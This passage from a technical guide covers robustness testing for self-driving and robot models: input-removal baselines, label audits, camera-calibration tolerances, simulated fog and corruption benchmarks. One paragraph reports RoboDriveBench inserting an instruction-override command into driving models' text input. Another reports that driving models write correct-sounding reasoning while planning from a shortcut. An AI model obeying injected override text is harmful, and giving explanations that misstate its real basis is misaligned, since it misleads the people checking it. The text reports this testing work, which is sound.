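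A self-driving team can check for hidden regularities by keeping whole groups out of training, such as one district, the most recent months, or every recording from one camera model, and comparing the score on those groups with the score on a random split. If each city in the data was recorded with a different type of camera, the team cannot separate the effect of the city from the effect of the camera until it records with more than one type of camera in the same city.

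Passing shows that a model does not rely on the particular places, dates or devices that the team held out, but it may still use a shortcut that exists everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at every new hospital, then fail on untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis. Testing a trained model in new cities has the same limit if all the cities share the regularity.

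### Removing the input that should matter

The hospital ranking in the pneumonia study is an input-removal baseline, a simple method that works without the input the task is supposed to depend on. If such a baseline scores nearly as well as the full system, the test provides little evidence that the system uses that input.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) checks for hidden regularities in the data used for end-to-end driving models, which use a single trained system to turn sensor data into a planned path. Many of these models also receive the car's ego status, meaning its own motion, including speed, acceleration and rate of turn. The paper uses the nuScenes dataset for an open-loop test, which compares the planned path for the next three seconds with the path the human driver took. The car never follows the plan, so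 the model's mistakes don't affect the situations it faces next.

Li and colleagues built a planner that received only the car's own motion and a driving command, with no camera input. They compared it with two well-known systems, VAD and UniAD, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed.

| Planner | Average distance from the driver's path | Planned paths that hit an obstacle | Planned paths that hit the road edge |
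|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The planner without cameras had a slightly smaller distance error than both full systems, largely because the car drives straight in 73.9% of the dataset. If a car accelerates gently at 0.2 metres per second squared, a prediction of constant speed is only 0.9 metres out after three seconds.

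Li and colleagues added a column showing how often each planner hit the road edge. The planner without cameras hit it almost twice as often as UniAD, so UniAD's cameras probably contributed something that the usual scores didn't reflect.

The researchers also ran the check by changing only the inputs to a trained model. When they fed VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything around the car, but its planned path hardly changed. When they set the speed input to 100 metres per second, VAD planned wildly impractical paths.

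Training a new model without an input shows how high a score is possible on the test without it, while blanking the input shows how much one particular model depends on it. A team should run both checks and score turns and junctions separately, since a model may need its cameras there even if it hardly uses them on straight roads.

If the score collapses when the images are blanked, as it should, the model is using the images, but it may rely on the wrong features. The network that classified stars by their position would also fail on blank images. The team can narrow this down by removing one thing at a time, such as the other cars or the background. But each edit produces images unlike those in training, which may cause part of any drop in the score.

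### Newer driving models

This shortcut remains a concern in more recent work. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists ego status alongside cameras and lidar as an input to end-to-end models. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the design of these models, which gives the planner direct access to the car's motion and lets it skip the harder task of interpreting the scene.

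The researchers' remedy, AdaptiveAD, has two branches that separate planning based on the scene from the influence of the car's own motion. They report that it relies much less on ego status and generalises better in complex scenes. But they were evaluating their own design, and they used an open-loop test on nuScenes, where most of the driving is straight.

Some newer models also receive part of their information as text and write out their reasoning before they plan a path, for example that a pedestrian ahead is a reason to slow down. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that this reasoning can mislead people who use it to check which rule the model follows. The models it studied could reason correctly but then plan a path using a shortcut from the text they had received instead of that reasoning. It also found that an earlier remedy, training on questions about what would happen if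 the car acted differently, had limited effect on this kind of shortcut.

A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model planned for the right reason. The input-removal check needs to cover the text as well as the images. A team can delete the stated speed, or replace the written reasoning with its opposite, and see whether the path changes. *More Than Meets the Eye?* introduces the Causal Probe, a diagnostic for such shortcuts that doesn't require retraining the model. Researchers are still asking how much these models depend on their cameras, as in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026).

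### Auditing the labels

Labels can also contain regularities. In the pneumonia study, people in Indiana labelled the images after reading the radiologists' reports, while NIH and Mount Sinai used two different programs to extract labels from reports. The Mount Sinai program counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues believe that this and the hospital's sicker patients could both have contributed to its high pneumonia rate. The label "pneumonia" therefore meant something slightly different at each site, and a network could improve its score by learning which definition applied.

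In driving data, a label is often a three-dimensional box around a car. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a lidar-based detector on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, and tested it on data Waymo recorded in three American cities. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres, its average precision was 11.9 out of 100. When they trained the same detector on Waymo's data instead, it scored 85.3.

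The German-trained detector found most of the cars, but its boxes were the wrong size. Lidar measures only the near side of a car, so a detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data, and the German cars were smaller. The test counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total volume the two boxes covered, exceeded 0.7. If a pickup truck is 5 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, and the detector draws a box of 4 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres inside the true one, the ratio is 10.8 to 18, or 0.6, and the detection counts as a miss.

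When Wang and colleagues gave each detected car a box of the correct size, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. Size therefore accounted for nearly nine tenths of the gap, although the two datasets also differed in their sensors, weather and times of day. The researchers checked whether labelling had caused the size difference, but most of the boxes fitted tightly around the lidar points, so they concluded that the cars themselves differed in size.

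Correct sizes are not available for real traffic, but average sizes are, for example from car sales. The researchers added the difference in average height, width and length between the two datasets to every labelled box in the German data. They stretched the lidar points inside each box to match, then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. This raised the score to 53.3 without any labelled American scenes. Further training on ten labelled American scenes gave a score of 70.9.

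Adding the difference to the detector's output was far less effective. It gave a score of 16.2 on Waymo's data and lowered the score on Argoverse, another American dataset, from 27.7 to 9.0. The detector already enlarged its boxes somewhat for larger cars, so adding a fixed amount could make them too large.

An audit should establish who or what made each label, using what information and what rule. The team can then have the same people relabel a random sample from every source, without telling them where each example came from. The team should also compare simple statistics across sources, such as the average size of a car or the share of images that contain a pedestrian. Comparing car sizes would have revealed the difference between German and American cars before anyone trained a detector.

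Labellers can agree with each other and still be wrong. If a person in dark clothing is invisible in a night-time image, everyone who labels that image will leave the person out, and a detector that misses the person will be scored as correct. To find such errors, the team needs information from outside the image, such as a lidar scan or a later frame in which the person walks into the light.

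## Checking what the model assumes about its sensors

A model also depends on the sensors that recorded its training data. A camera's intrinsics are its internal geometry, mainly its focal length and image centre. Its extrinsics are its position and orientation on the vehicle or robot. If a team records everything with one type of car, the intrinsics and extrinsics barely vary, and testing on a held-out city or month won't show how the model performs when they change.

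### Distance from a single image

Software can calculate distance from a single image if the camera is level and the ground is flat. Suppose the camera is at height *H*, and the wheels of the car ahead touch the road at distance *z*. The line of sight from the camera to that point drops by *H* over the distance *z*. In the image, the point appears *v* − *c* pixels below the horizon, where *v* is the point's row and *c* is the row of the image centre, which is also the horizon for a level camera. With the focal length *f* in pixels, similar triangles give

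(*v* − *c*) / *f* = *H* / *z*, and therefore *z* = *fH* / (*v* − *c*)

If *f* is 1000 and *H* is 1.5 metres, a point 50 pixels below the horizon is 30 metres away. If the camera is on a taller vehicle, at 1.8 metres, a point 50 pixels below the horizon is 36 metres away. Software that still assumes 1.5 metres will calculate 30 metres, and all its other distances will also be 17% too short.

An error in the focal length has the same proportional effect. Suppose an engineer halves the size of the images to save computing time but leaves *f* at 1000. The 50 pixels become 25, and the software calculates 60 metres instead of 30.

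Errors in pitch, the camera's tilt up or down, are worse because their effect grows with distance. An error of 0.5 degrees shifts every point near the horizon by about 8.7 pixels. That hardly matters for a nearby car 100 pixels below the horizon, but it matters much more for a car 60 metres away, which is only 25 pixels below it.

| True distance | Calculated if the camera tilts up 0.5° | Calculated if it tilts down 0.5° |
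|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 14 m | 16 m |
| 30 m | 26 m | 36 m |
| 60 m | 44 m | 92 m |
| 100 m | 63 m | 239 m |

Braking tips a car's nose down, so software that doesn't correct for the tilt would overestimate the distance to an obstacle just as the car is stopping for it.

If the software knows the downward pitch *δ*, it can correct for it. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, a study of camera height, give a general formula that in the simplest case becomes

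*z* = *H* / [((*v* − *c*) / *f*) cos *δ* + sin *δ*]

Even with the correct pitch, the software will misjudge distances if the road isn't flat. Suppose the road climbs at 1% from just in front of the car. At 60 metres, its surface is 0.6 metres higher than a flat road would be, so the wheels of another car there appear only 15 pixels below the horizon, and the software calculates a distance of 100 metres.

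### Detectors at a new camera height

A learned detector may contain none of these formulas, but it can still learn from its training images that objects lower in the picture are usually closer. The exact relationship it learns holds only for the camera height in those images.

Kumar and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator where they could change only the camera's height. They trained GUP Net, a detector that uses one camera, on 25,000 images taken from the height of a passenger car. They then tested it with the camera 0.70 metres lower, as on a small delivery robot, and 0.76 metres higher, as on a truck. The scores are average precision out of 100.

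| Detector | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUP Net, trained at car height | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| GUP Net with CHARM3R, trained at car height | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 |
| GUP Net, trained at the height of the test | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

The last row shows that the new views were not harder in themselves. The detector failed because it had learned from a different height.

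Most of the loss came from errors in predicted distance. When the researchers replaced only the predicted depths with the true ones, the score rose from 7.2 to 39.0 for the higher camera and from 9.5 to 34.8 for the lower one. Correcting only the predicted sizes made almost no difference. On average, the depths were 0.63 metres too short with the camera raised and 0.53 metres too long with it lowered. These errors mattered because the test required the predicted and true boxes to have an overlap ratio of at least 0.7. A perfectly sized box around a car 4 metres long fails once it is about 0.7 metres too near or too far.

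Errors in estimating distance also limit detectors that cover a much wider range of objects. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built WildDet3D, which finds objects named in a text prompt and estimates the camera's intrinsics if the user doesn't supply them. Giving it the true depth of the scene raised its average precision from 22.6 to 41.6.

CHARM3R combines two ways of estimating depth that err in opposite directions. One is regression, in which the network predicts depth directly from the image, as GUP Net does. Raising the camera moves every object down in the image, and the network has learned that lower objects are closer, so it underestimates their distance. If it relied on vertical position alone, raising the camera from 1.5 to 2.26 metres would make a car at 30 metres seem only 20 metres away. The measured average error was much smaller, so the network probably also uses other cues,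 such as the object's apparent size.

The other estimate uses the ground formula. The network predicts where the bottom of the object meets the road, and the formula converts that point into a distance using the camera's new height, which someone has to supply. A version that used only this estimate made the opposite errors, overestimating depth by 0.55 metres with the camera raised and underestimating it by 0.80 metres with the camera lowered.

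Kumar and colleagues offer a proof of this second pattern, but it leaves out how far the object moves in the image. With the true contact point, that movement would exactly cancel the change in height, and the formula would give the correct distance. The pattern more likely arises because the network places the contact point too close to where it would have been in the training images. The measured errors are therefore better evidence for the pattern than the proof is.

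CHARM3R takes the plain average of the two estimates, which brought the mean depth error below 0.1 metres at both new heights. A version that learned how to weight them scored slightly better at the training height (56.5) but only 8.3 and 9.5 at the new ones. Regression was more accurate at the training height, so using the ground estimate would have done little to reduce error during training.

CHARM3R's scores remain far below those of detectors trained at the height at which they are tested, and its gains in simulation barely carried over to real images. The researchers trained it on nuScenes, recorded with a camera 1.51 metres above the road, and tested it on CODa, which a robot recorded on a university campus from 0.75 metres. CHARM3R raised the score for cars from 0.02 to 0.30, while a detector trained on CODa scored 28.56. The researchers attribute the low scores to the many differences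 between the two datasets besides camera height.

### Changing the whole set of cameras

Most automated vehicles use several cameras, whose number, direction, height and focal length can differ between fleets. In *CoIn3D*, Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one company's set of cameras and tested them on another's. This table gives the mean average precision, out of 100, of BEVDepth, a detector that merges all the camera images into one map seen from above.

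| Trained on | Tested on | Unmodified | With CoIn3D | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Waymo | 4.0 | 38.1 | 55.2 |
| nuScenes | Lyft | 11.2 | 37.5 | 60.2 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 3.2 | 34.9 | 47.5 |
| Lyft | nuScenes | 10.2 | 30.3 | 47.5 |

CoIn3D gives the network a description of each camera. It first corrects for focal length. Doubling the focal length makes a car appear twice as wide and tall, so the car covers four times as many pixels and can look closer than it is. CoIn3D compensates by dividing the network's image features by the square of the focal length. It then adds three maps, which record for every pixel the distance to flat ground, how quickly that distance grows from one row to the next, and the direction and position of the line of sight.

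The method also creates new training images by building a three-dimensional model of each recorded scene and rendering it with other focal lengths and camera positions.

The researchers added these parts one at a time for the move from nuScenes to Waymo. The rendered images alone left the score at 4.1. Adding the focal-length correction raised it to 33.2, and the three maps together raised it to 38.1. Varied images helped little when the network had no suitable way to account for the camera that took them.

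The datasets also differ in their cities, vehicles and labels, so cameras don't account for all of the original drop. The German-trained lidar detector lost most of its score because of the size of American cars alone. But correcting for focal length wouldn't remove any of these other differences, so the 29-point gain is good evidence that the cameras caused much of the failure.

### When the calibration is wrong

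The more a detector relies on a description of its cameras, the more an error in that description can reduce its accuracy. Ulurak and Kıraç (2026), in *MonoMIP*, measured this for a detector that uses camera height directly. MonoMIP projects image features onto four horizontal planes, from the road surface up to roughly the height of a car's roof. It needs several planes because the ground formula assumes that every point lies on the road, so it misplaces anything higher. With a camera at 1.65 metres, the formula would place a point half a metre up on a car 30 metres away 13 metres too far back.

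After training, the researchers left the images unchanged but shifted all four planes up or down, as if someone had entered the wrong camera height.

| Error in camera height | Average precision | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 m | 22.0 | 3.9 |
| −0.10 m | 23.5 | 2.3 |
| None | 25.8 | |
| +0.10 m | 22.7 | 3.2 |
| +0.20 m | 19.2 | 6.6 |

An error of 10 centimetres therefore lowers the score by about a tenth. Ten training runs of the same design scored between 24.8 and 25.8, so the drop is well outside the normal variation between runs.

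The loss might have been larger if MonoMIP had relied on the planes alone. It first estimates depth from the object's size, using *z* = *fh* / *p*, and then adds a learned correction. Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *h* is the object's predicted height in metres, and *p* is its height in the image in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall that spans 50 pixels is 30 metres away, whatever the height of the camera. The estimate does depend on the focal length, and the researchers found that it caused most of the detector's sensitivity to focal-length errors. They did not test pitch errors or roads that aren't flat, the two cases in which the ground formula fails most severely at long range.

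Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, studied errors in a camera's extrinsics, which are its position and direction. They started from BEVFormer, a detector that also builds a map seen from above. For each place on the map, BEVFormer uses the extrinsics to calculate where it should appear in each image, and collects features from there. If the extrinsics are wrong, it collects them from the wrong part of the image. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, a 15-degree error in direction shifts a point at the image centre by 268 pixels.

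NCGR adds small networks that shift each of these points before BEVFormer collects the features. During training, it learns to make the map built from disturbed extrinsics match the map built from correct ones. In the main test, each disturbed camera had random errors of up to 15 degrees and 0.1 metres on every axis. Results are given as nuScenes detection scores out of 100, which combine average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. CAPE is an existing detector designed to depend less on exact extrinsics.

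| Detector | Correct extrinsics | One camera disturbed | Five cameras disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 51.8 | 46.2 | 28.0 |
| CAPE | 54.3 | 46.4 | 33.2 |
| NCGR | 52.0 | 48.2 | 39.7 |

The comparison favours NCGR, because it was trained on errors of the same kind and the other two were trained in their standard way. When the researchers switched off the shift in the trained model, its score with five disturbed cameras fell from 39.7 to 34.3, still well above BEVFormer's 28.0. About half of NCGR's advantage over BEVFormer therefore came from something other than the shift, probably the training on such errors.

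Pan and colleagues also drew new errors for every frame in this test, whereas a knocked camera stays in its new position. They changed the extrinsics but not the images, so the image features that control the strength of NCGR's correction contained no sign of which camera was wrong. NCGR can make such errors less damaging, but this test doesn't support using its control signal to detect calibration errors.

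### Exposure and image processing

A camera's settings affect its images as much as its position does. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the picture. Suppose a car turns at 20 degrees per second and its camera has a focal length of 1000 pixels. An exposure of 1/100 second blurs the scene by about 3.5 pixels, and one of 1/30 second by about 12. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 60 metres away is only about 8 pixels wide in the image. If the camera lengthens its exposure automatically at dusk, the detector may lose distant pedestrians even though the picture looks bright enough.

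Researchers often imitate changes in lighting and camera settings by editing finished images. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of about 202,000 pictures taken with a real camera under varied lighting and camera settings. Methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs did not work well under these changes. Training on varied lighting and settings, in addition to the usual digital edits, made classifiers more robust to both real and digital changes. The study also found that choosing better camera settings could improve accuracy considerably without a larger model. The task was to name the object in a picture, so the results don't establish how much accuracy a driving system would lose.

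After the exposure, the camera's software adjusts colour and contrast, reduces noise and compresses the image. A supplier can change any of these steps in an update without changing the lens or mount. The team should record the camera's software version and settings with every drive. If it also keeps some unprocessed sensor data, it can run the old and new processing on the same scenes and compare the detector's results before installing an update.

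### Timing between sensors

Combining camera and lidar data requires both to be from the same moment. A car at 120 km/h travels 1.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, so if its lidar scan is 50 milliseconds older than the image, the scan puts a stopped car 1.7 metres out of place. For an oncoming car at the same speed, the error is 3.3 metres. A lidar that rotates ten times a second takes 100 milliseconds to complete each scan, during which the car carrying it moves 3.3 metres.

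Software can correct for the car's own movement if the timestamps are right. Other vehicles also move between the two measurements, and the software has to estimate their speed before it can correct for that.

A timing error can look like an error in the extrinsics. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds has the same effect as pointing the camera 1 degree to the side, which shifts an object 60 metres away by about 1 metre. The error disappears when the car stops, so a technician who checks the alignment in a workshop won't find it. The team can look for it by comparing alignment on straight roads and in bends. The team can also shift one sensor's timestamps by 10, 20 and 50 milliseconds in recorded drives and measure how much each delay reduces accuracy.

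### Lidar beams and placement

Many lidars scan with a fixed number of laser beams, stacked at different vertical angles. If the beams are spread evenly over 40 degrees, the number that reach a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 60 metres depends strongly on how many beams that model of lidar has.

| Beams | Gap between beams at 60 m | Beams that hit the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.35 m | 1 or 2 |
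| 64 | 0.67 m | 2 or 3 |
| 128 | 0.33 m | 5 or 6 |

A detector trained on data from a 128-beam lidar learned to recognise a person at this distance from five or six rows of points. With a 32-beam unit it gets only one or two rows, even if both units have the same advertised range. A team can easily test the effect by deleting rows from recorded scans.

Mounting height changes which nearby objects the lidar can detect. If the lowest beam points 15 degrees below horizontal, it reaches the ground 6.7 metres from a lidar mounted at 1.8 metres, and 11.2 metres from one mounted at 3 metres. Three metres from the higher lidar, the lowest beam is 2.2 metres above the ground and passes over a child. The team needs a simulator or new recordings to reproduce this change, because deleting points from existing scans can't add the surfaces that only the new position reveals.

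### Robot policies

Robot arms depend on camera position in much the same way. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. If every training example comes from one fixed camera, the model can learn to link image positions directly to arm movements. Turning a camera by 5 degrees shifts the apparent position of an object 1 metre away by almost 9 centimetres, enough to make a gripper miss a cup.

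*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested several such models on simulated tasks while changing seven things, including the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the lighting and the layout of objects. Changes to the viewpoint and starting position were among the most damaging. Modest changes cut success rates from 95% to below 30%.

The starting position matters because a model can succeed on the original tasks by repeating a familiar path, which leads to the wrong place if the arm starts somewhere else. Rewording the instructions had little effect on the models, but further tests suggested that they tended to ignore the instructions altogether. Stable performance under a change can therefore mean that a model isn't using the input at all, which the input-removal check would reveal.

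These results come from simulation, so they do not measure how often any robot fails in a factory. Even so, a team that moves a camera or changes the arm's resting position should treat the robot as untested until it has repeated the tasks.

### Setting the tolerance

A team can use the same approach as the MonoMIP test to decide how accurately its technicians must keep the sensors aligned.

1. List every sensor parameter, such as height, pitch, focal length, exposure and time delay, with the range it might reach in service.
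2. Change one parameter at a time, in small steps and in both directions, and keep the same test scenes throughout.
3. Plot the loss against the size of the change, with separate curves for the conditions that matter most, such as distant cars or pedestrians at night.
4. Choose the largest loss that the system can afford, and read off the change that causes it.
5. Subtract the error of the workshop's own measurements. The remainder is the tolerance for maintenance.

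Changing only the recorded value is easy, but it doesn't fully reproduce the effect of moving the camera, which also changes the images. In the MonoMIP test, the images still came from the camera height used in training. The team should therefore confirm a few points on each curve by physically moving the camera.

Suppose a team using MonoMIP can accept losing one point of average precision. If the loss grows linearly up to the first measured step, the height can be off by about 3 centimetres in the more sensitive direction. Linear growth is only a guess, which the team should check by testing steps of 1 or 2 centimetres. If the workshop can measure height to within 1 centimetre, that leaves 2 centimetres for drift. If mounts drift by up to half a centimetre a month, the workshop has to check them at least every four months.

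Parameters can also change together. For example, heavy luggage in the boot lowers the back of a car and tilts its camera up. After testing each parameter alone, the team should test likely combinations, because two errors that are each within tolerance may together cause more than the permitted loss.

Some tolerances are too tight for any workshop to maintain. The motorway camera in the register is mounted at 1.40 metres and must detect a stopped car 110 metres away. Suppose it calculates distance with the ground formula, has a focal length of 1000 pixels, and is allowed to overestimate this distance by at most 10%. The camera could then sit almost 13 centimetres too low, but it could tilt down by only 0.07 degrees. In a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, it tilts that much when the front suspension sinks about 3 millimetres more than the rear, and ordinary braking moves the suspension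 much further. Recalibrating more often would not help, so the system has to measure its pitch continuously while driving or use another method to judge long distances.

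## Testing with artificially degraded sensor data

A tolerance test changes a sensor's geometry by known amounts and measures how much performance drops. Engineers can test the effects of fog, darkness, dirt and electronic faults in much the same way. In a corruption test, they degrade recorded sensor data by a known type and amount, run the system on it, and compare the score with the one on the original data. This takes less work than testing in real conditions because the recordings already have labels and engineers don't have to collect new data in fog. But the results become less reliable the more the artificial degradation differs from the real effect.

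### From the register to a test

The team starts from its register of assumptions. Each row about the scene or a sensor suggests something to degrade and a unit for measuring how badly. For the motorway camera, four of the rows might become:

| Assumption | Degradation | Unit of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast that fades with distance | Visibility in metres |
| Sun glare | A white patch with haze around it | Share of the image that is pure white |
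| Lens dirt | Dark or blurred patches | Share of the lens covered |
| Lane paint | Fainter lines | Contrast between line and road |

The severities should run from barely noticeable to somewhat beyond the limit of the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD requires 150 metres of visibility, the levels might be 1,000, 500, 250, 150 and 100 metres. The last level shows how quickly performance falls if the car drives into thicker fog without recognising it.

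The team applies each level of degradation to clean recordings that it kept out of training. Every camera and lidar has to receive the same fog, and the degradation has to be consistent from one frame to the next, so dirt stays in one place on the lens while the scene moves behind it. The labels remain valid even for a car that the fog hides completely, because the car would still be there in real fog. If the degradation shifts or rotates the image, the team has to move the labels to match.

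The team then scores the detector separately at each severity and on important subsets, such as stopped cars more than 80 metres away. Since the clean and degraded scenes are otherwise identical, the team can list the cars that the detector found in the clean scenes but missed in the degraded ones.

### Mean corruption error

The best-known summary score comes from ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created it by applying 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five severities. For each corruption, they calculated

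corruption error = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*B*₁ + *B*₂ + *B*₃ + *B*₄ + *B*₅)

where *E*ₛ is the classifier's error rate at severity *s*, and *B*ₛ is the error rate of a baseline, the older network AlexNet. Dividing by the baseline adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. If a classifier's error rates in fog are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, they sum to 2.0. If AlexNet's sum to 3.2, the corruption error is 2.0 / 3.2, or 62.5%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions.

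A classifier can achieve a low mCE by being more accurate on every kind of image. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also subtracted each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones. If the classifier in the example gets 24% of clean images wrong and AlexNet gets 44% wrong, the extra errors sum to 0.8 and 1.0, which gives a relative corruption error of 80%. On this measure, the newer networks of the time were no more robust than AlexNet, although their mCE was much lower.

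A team developing self-driving software can use its previous version as the baseline. The team should also keep the error rate for each corruption, because an average over 15 corruptions can hide a complete failure on one of them.

### Simulating fog

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds scattered light of its own. A standard formula for the brightness *I* of a pixel is

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*)

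where *J* is the pixel's brightness in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the fog, *d* is the distance to the object in metres, and *β* describes how strongly the fog weakens light per metre. The fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera is *t*.

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/*β*. With *β* = 0.03 per metre, visibility is about 100 metres. A car 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 255, the car has a brightness of 50, the road behind it 150, and the fog 200. In the foggy image, the car has a brightness of 167 and the road 189, so the difference shrinks from 100 to 22.

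A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back, so its reflection from the same car returns with exp(−3), or 5%, of its clear-air strength.

The formula can also turn a test result into a limit for the ODD. If the detector needs 10% of the clear-air contrast to find a stopped car, it can find one up to 2.3/*β* metres away. The motorway car needs 110 metres to stop, so *β* can be at most 0.021, and visibility must be at least 143 metres.

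Such a limit is provisional, because the formula leaves out several effects:

- Real fog drifts in banks, while the formula usually assumes the same density everywhere.
- Light can scatter more than once, which blurs outlines and creates a glow around headlamps.
- Droplets settle on the lens.
- Droplets also reflect lidar pulses, which can create false points in front of the car.
- The calculation needs a distance for every pixel, and errors in those distances put the wrong amount of fog on an object.

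Simulated fog also makes camera noise too weak. The clean recording already contains noise, and the formula shrinks it along with the contrast, but a real camera adds much of its noise after the light has passed through the fog. If brightness in the clean image varies randomly by 3 levels, the variation on a simulated car at 50 metres is only 0.7, so a network may detect the car more easily than it would in real fog. Adding new noise after simulating the fog reduces this error.

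Some tests don't use distance at all. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern, so it obscures near and far objects alike.

### Path errors and collisions

RoboBEV, a 2023 benchmark, introduced corruption tests for bird's-eye-view (BEV) perception, including faults such as lost frames and damaged cameras. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) drew on RoboBEV to build RoboDriveBench, which also tests the planned path. They degraded images and lidar scans from nuScenes with fog, snow, rain, darkness, excess brightness and motion, mostly at three severities, and compared seven driving systems. This table gives the average results in fog for four of them.

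| System | Path error, clean | Path error, fog | Collisions, clean | Collisions, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (cameras) | 0.66 m | 0.81 m | 0.13% | 0.56% |
| OpenEMMA (camera and past motion) | 0.95 m | 1.08 m | 0.58% | 0.57% |
| RoboDriveVLM (cameras) | 0.43 m | 0.62 m | 0.18% | 0.29% |
| RoboDriveVLM (cameras, lidar, radar) | 0.39 m | 0.41 m | 0.14% | 0.17% |

UniAD's path error rose by 23%, but its collision rate more than quadrupled. A path 15 centimetres further off may be harmless on an empty road but hit a parked car on a narrow one, so a team that measured only average path error would miss the danger. The collision figures are less precise than they look, since 0.13% of the benchmark's 5,689 frames is only about seven frames.

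OpenEMMA's path error stayed between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under all six degradations. This apparent robustness may only mean that the model hardly uses the images, since it also receives five seconds of the car's past speed and curvature. Running it without images would test this. Liao and colleagues used their own reimplementation rather than the original OpenEMMA.

RoboDriveBench also corrupts the written instructions that some of these systems receive. When the researchers inserted a command to ignore everything else, the RoboDriveVLM version with all three sensors produced no valid path for 2,916 of the 5,689 frames. Its average error stayed at 0.40 metres because the average covered only valid paths. Liao and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the relative error by one plus the share of invalid outputs, which gave 151% of the clean error. But this penalty can at most double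 the score, so a team should report invalid outputs separately.

### Explanations in fog

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, on 1,996 scenes under eight degradations. The model planned a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers measured the average distance between this path and the human driver's, and how much each degradation changed the model's path and explanation.

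| Degradation | Average error | Explanations changed | Paths changed by more than "5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | | |
| Weakest noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Darkness | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

In one case, the model's explanation before the degradation was that it was keeping its distance from the car ahead. After the degradation, its plan was to continue in its lane because nothing needed attention. Its output expressed the same confidence both times. The path changed by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

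Priyadershi and Frtunikj define these distances as the square root of the sum of the squared changes at all 64 points along the path. A path that shifts by about 0.6 metres at every point therefore has a total change of 5 metres. If the change grows steadily along the path, the same total puts the last point about 1.1 metres out of place. They suggest that a change of 5 metres is enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed, but neither of these shifts would do that.

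A changed path is also not necessarily worse. Heavy fog changed nearly half the paths by more than the threshold but increased the average error by only 9 centimetres.

Some of the changes may have little to do with fog. The weakest noise had no measurable effect on average error, but it still changed 18% of the explanations. The model picks its words partly at random, and even with the random seed fixed, as it was here, a tiny change in the image can change which word it picks. Rerunning the clean images with several seeds would show how often the explanation and path change without any degradation.

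Both studies used open-loop tests, so they can't show whether the system would correct a bad path a moment later or drive into a worse position. A simulator that feeds each action back into the next scene can test this.

### Training on the test's own corruptions

A model can score well because its developers trained it on the same degradations that appear in the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *LAION-C* with six artificial distortions, including one that rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures. A large classifier recognised 45.2% of the mosaics at first, and 80.6% after further training on images with the test's distortions. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, so testing it on those would not have revealed the further training.

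The benefit of training on one kind of degradation may not extend to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and cited earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types.

Developers can check for this by keeping some degradations out of training. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *RESBev*, using a test of ten degradations that follows RoboBEV's protocol. RESBev is an add-on that predicts the current BEV map from the previous one and the car's motion, then corrects the prediction using the current images. The researchers trained it on fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two deliberate attacks, and left out snow, darkness, blank cameras, noise and a third attack until the test. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas, out of 100.

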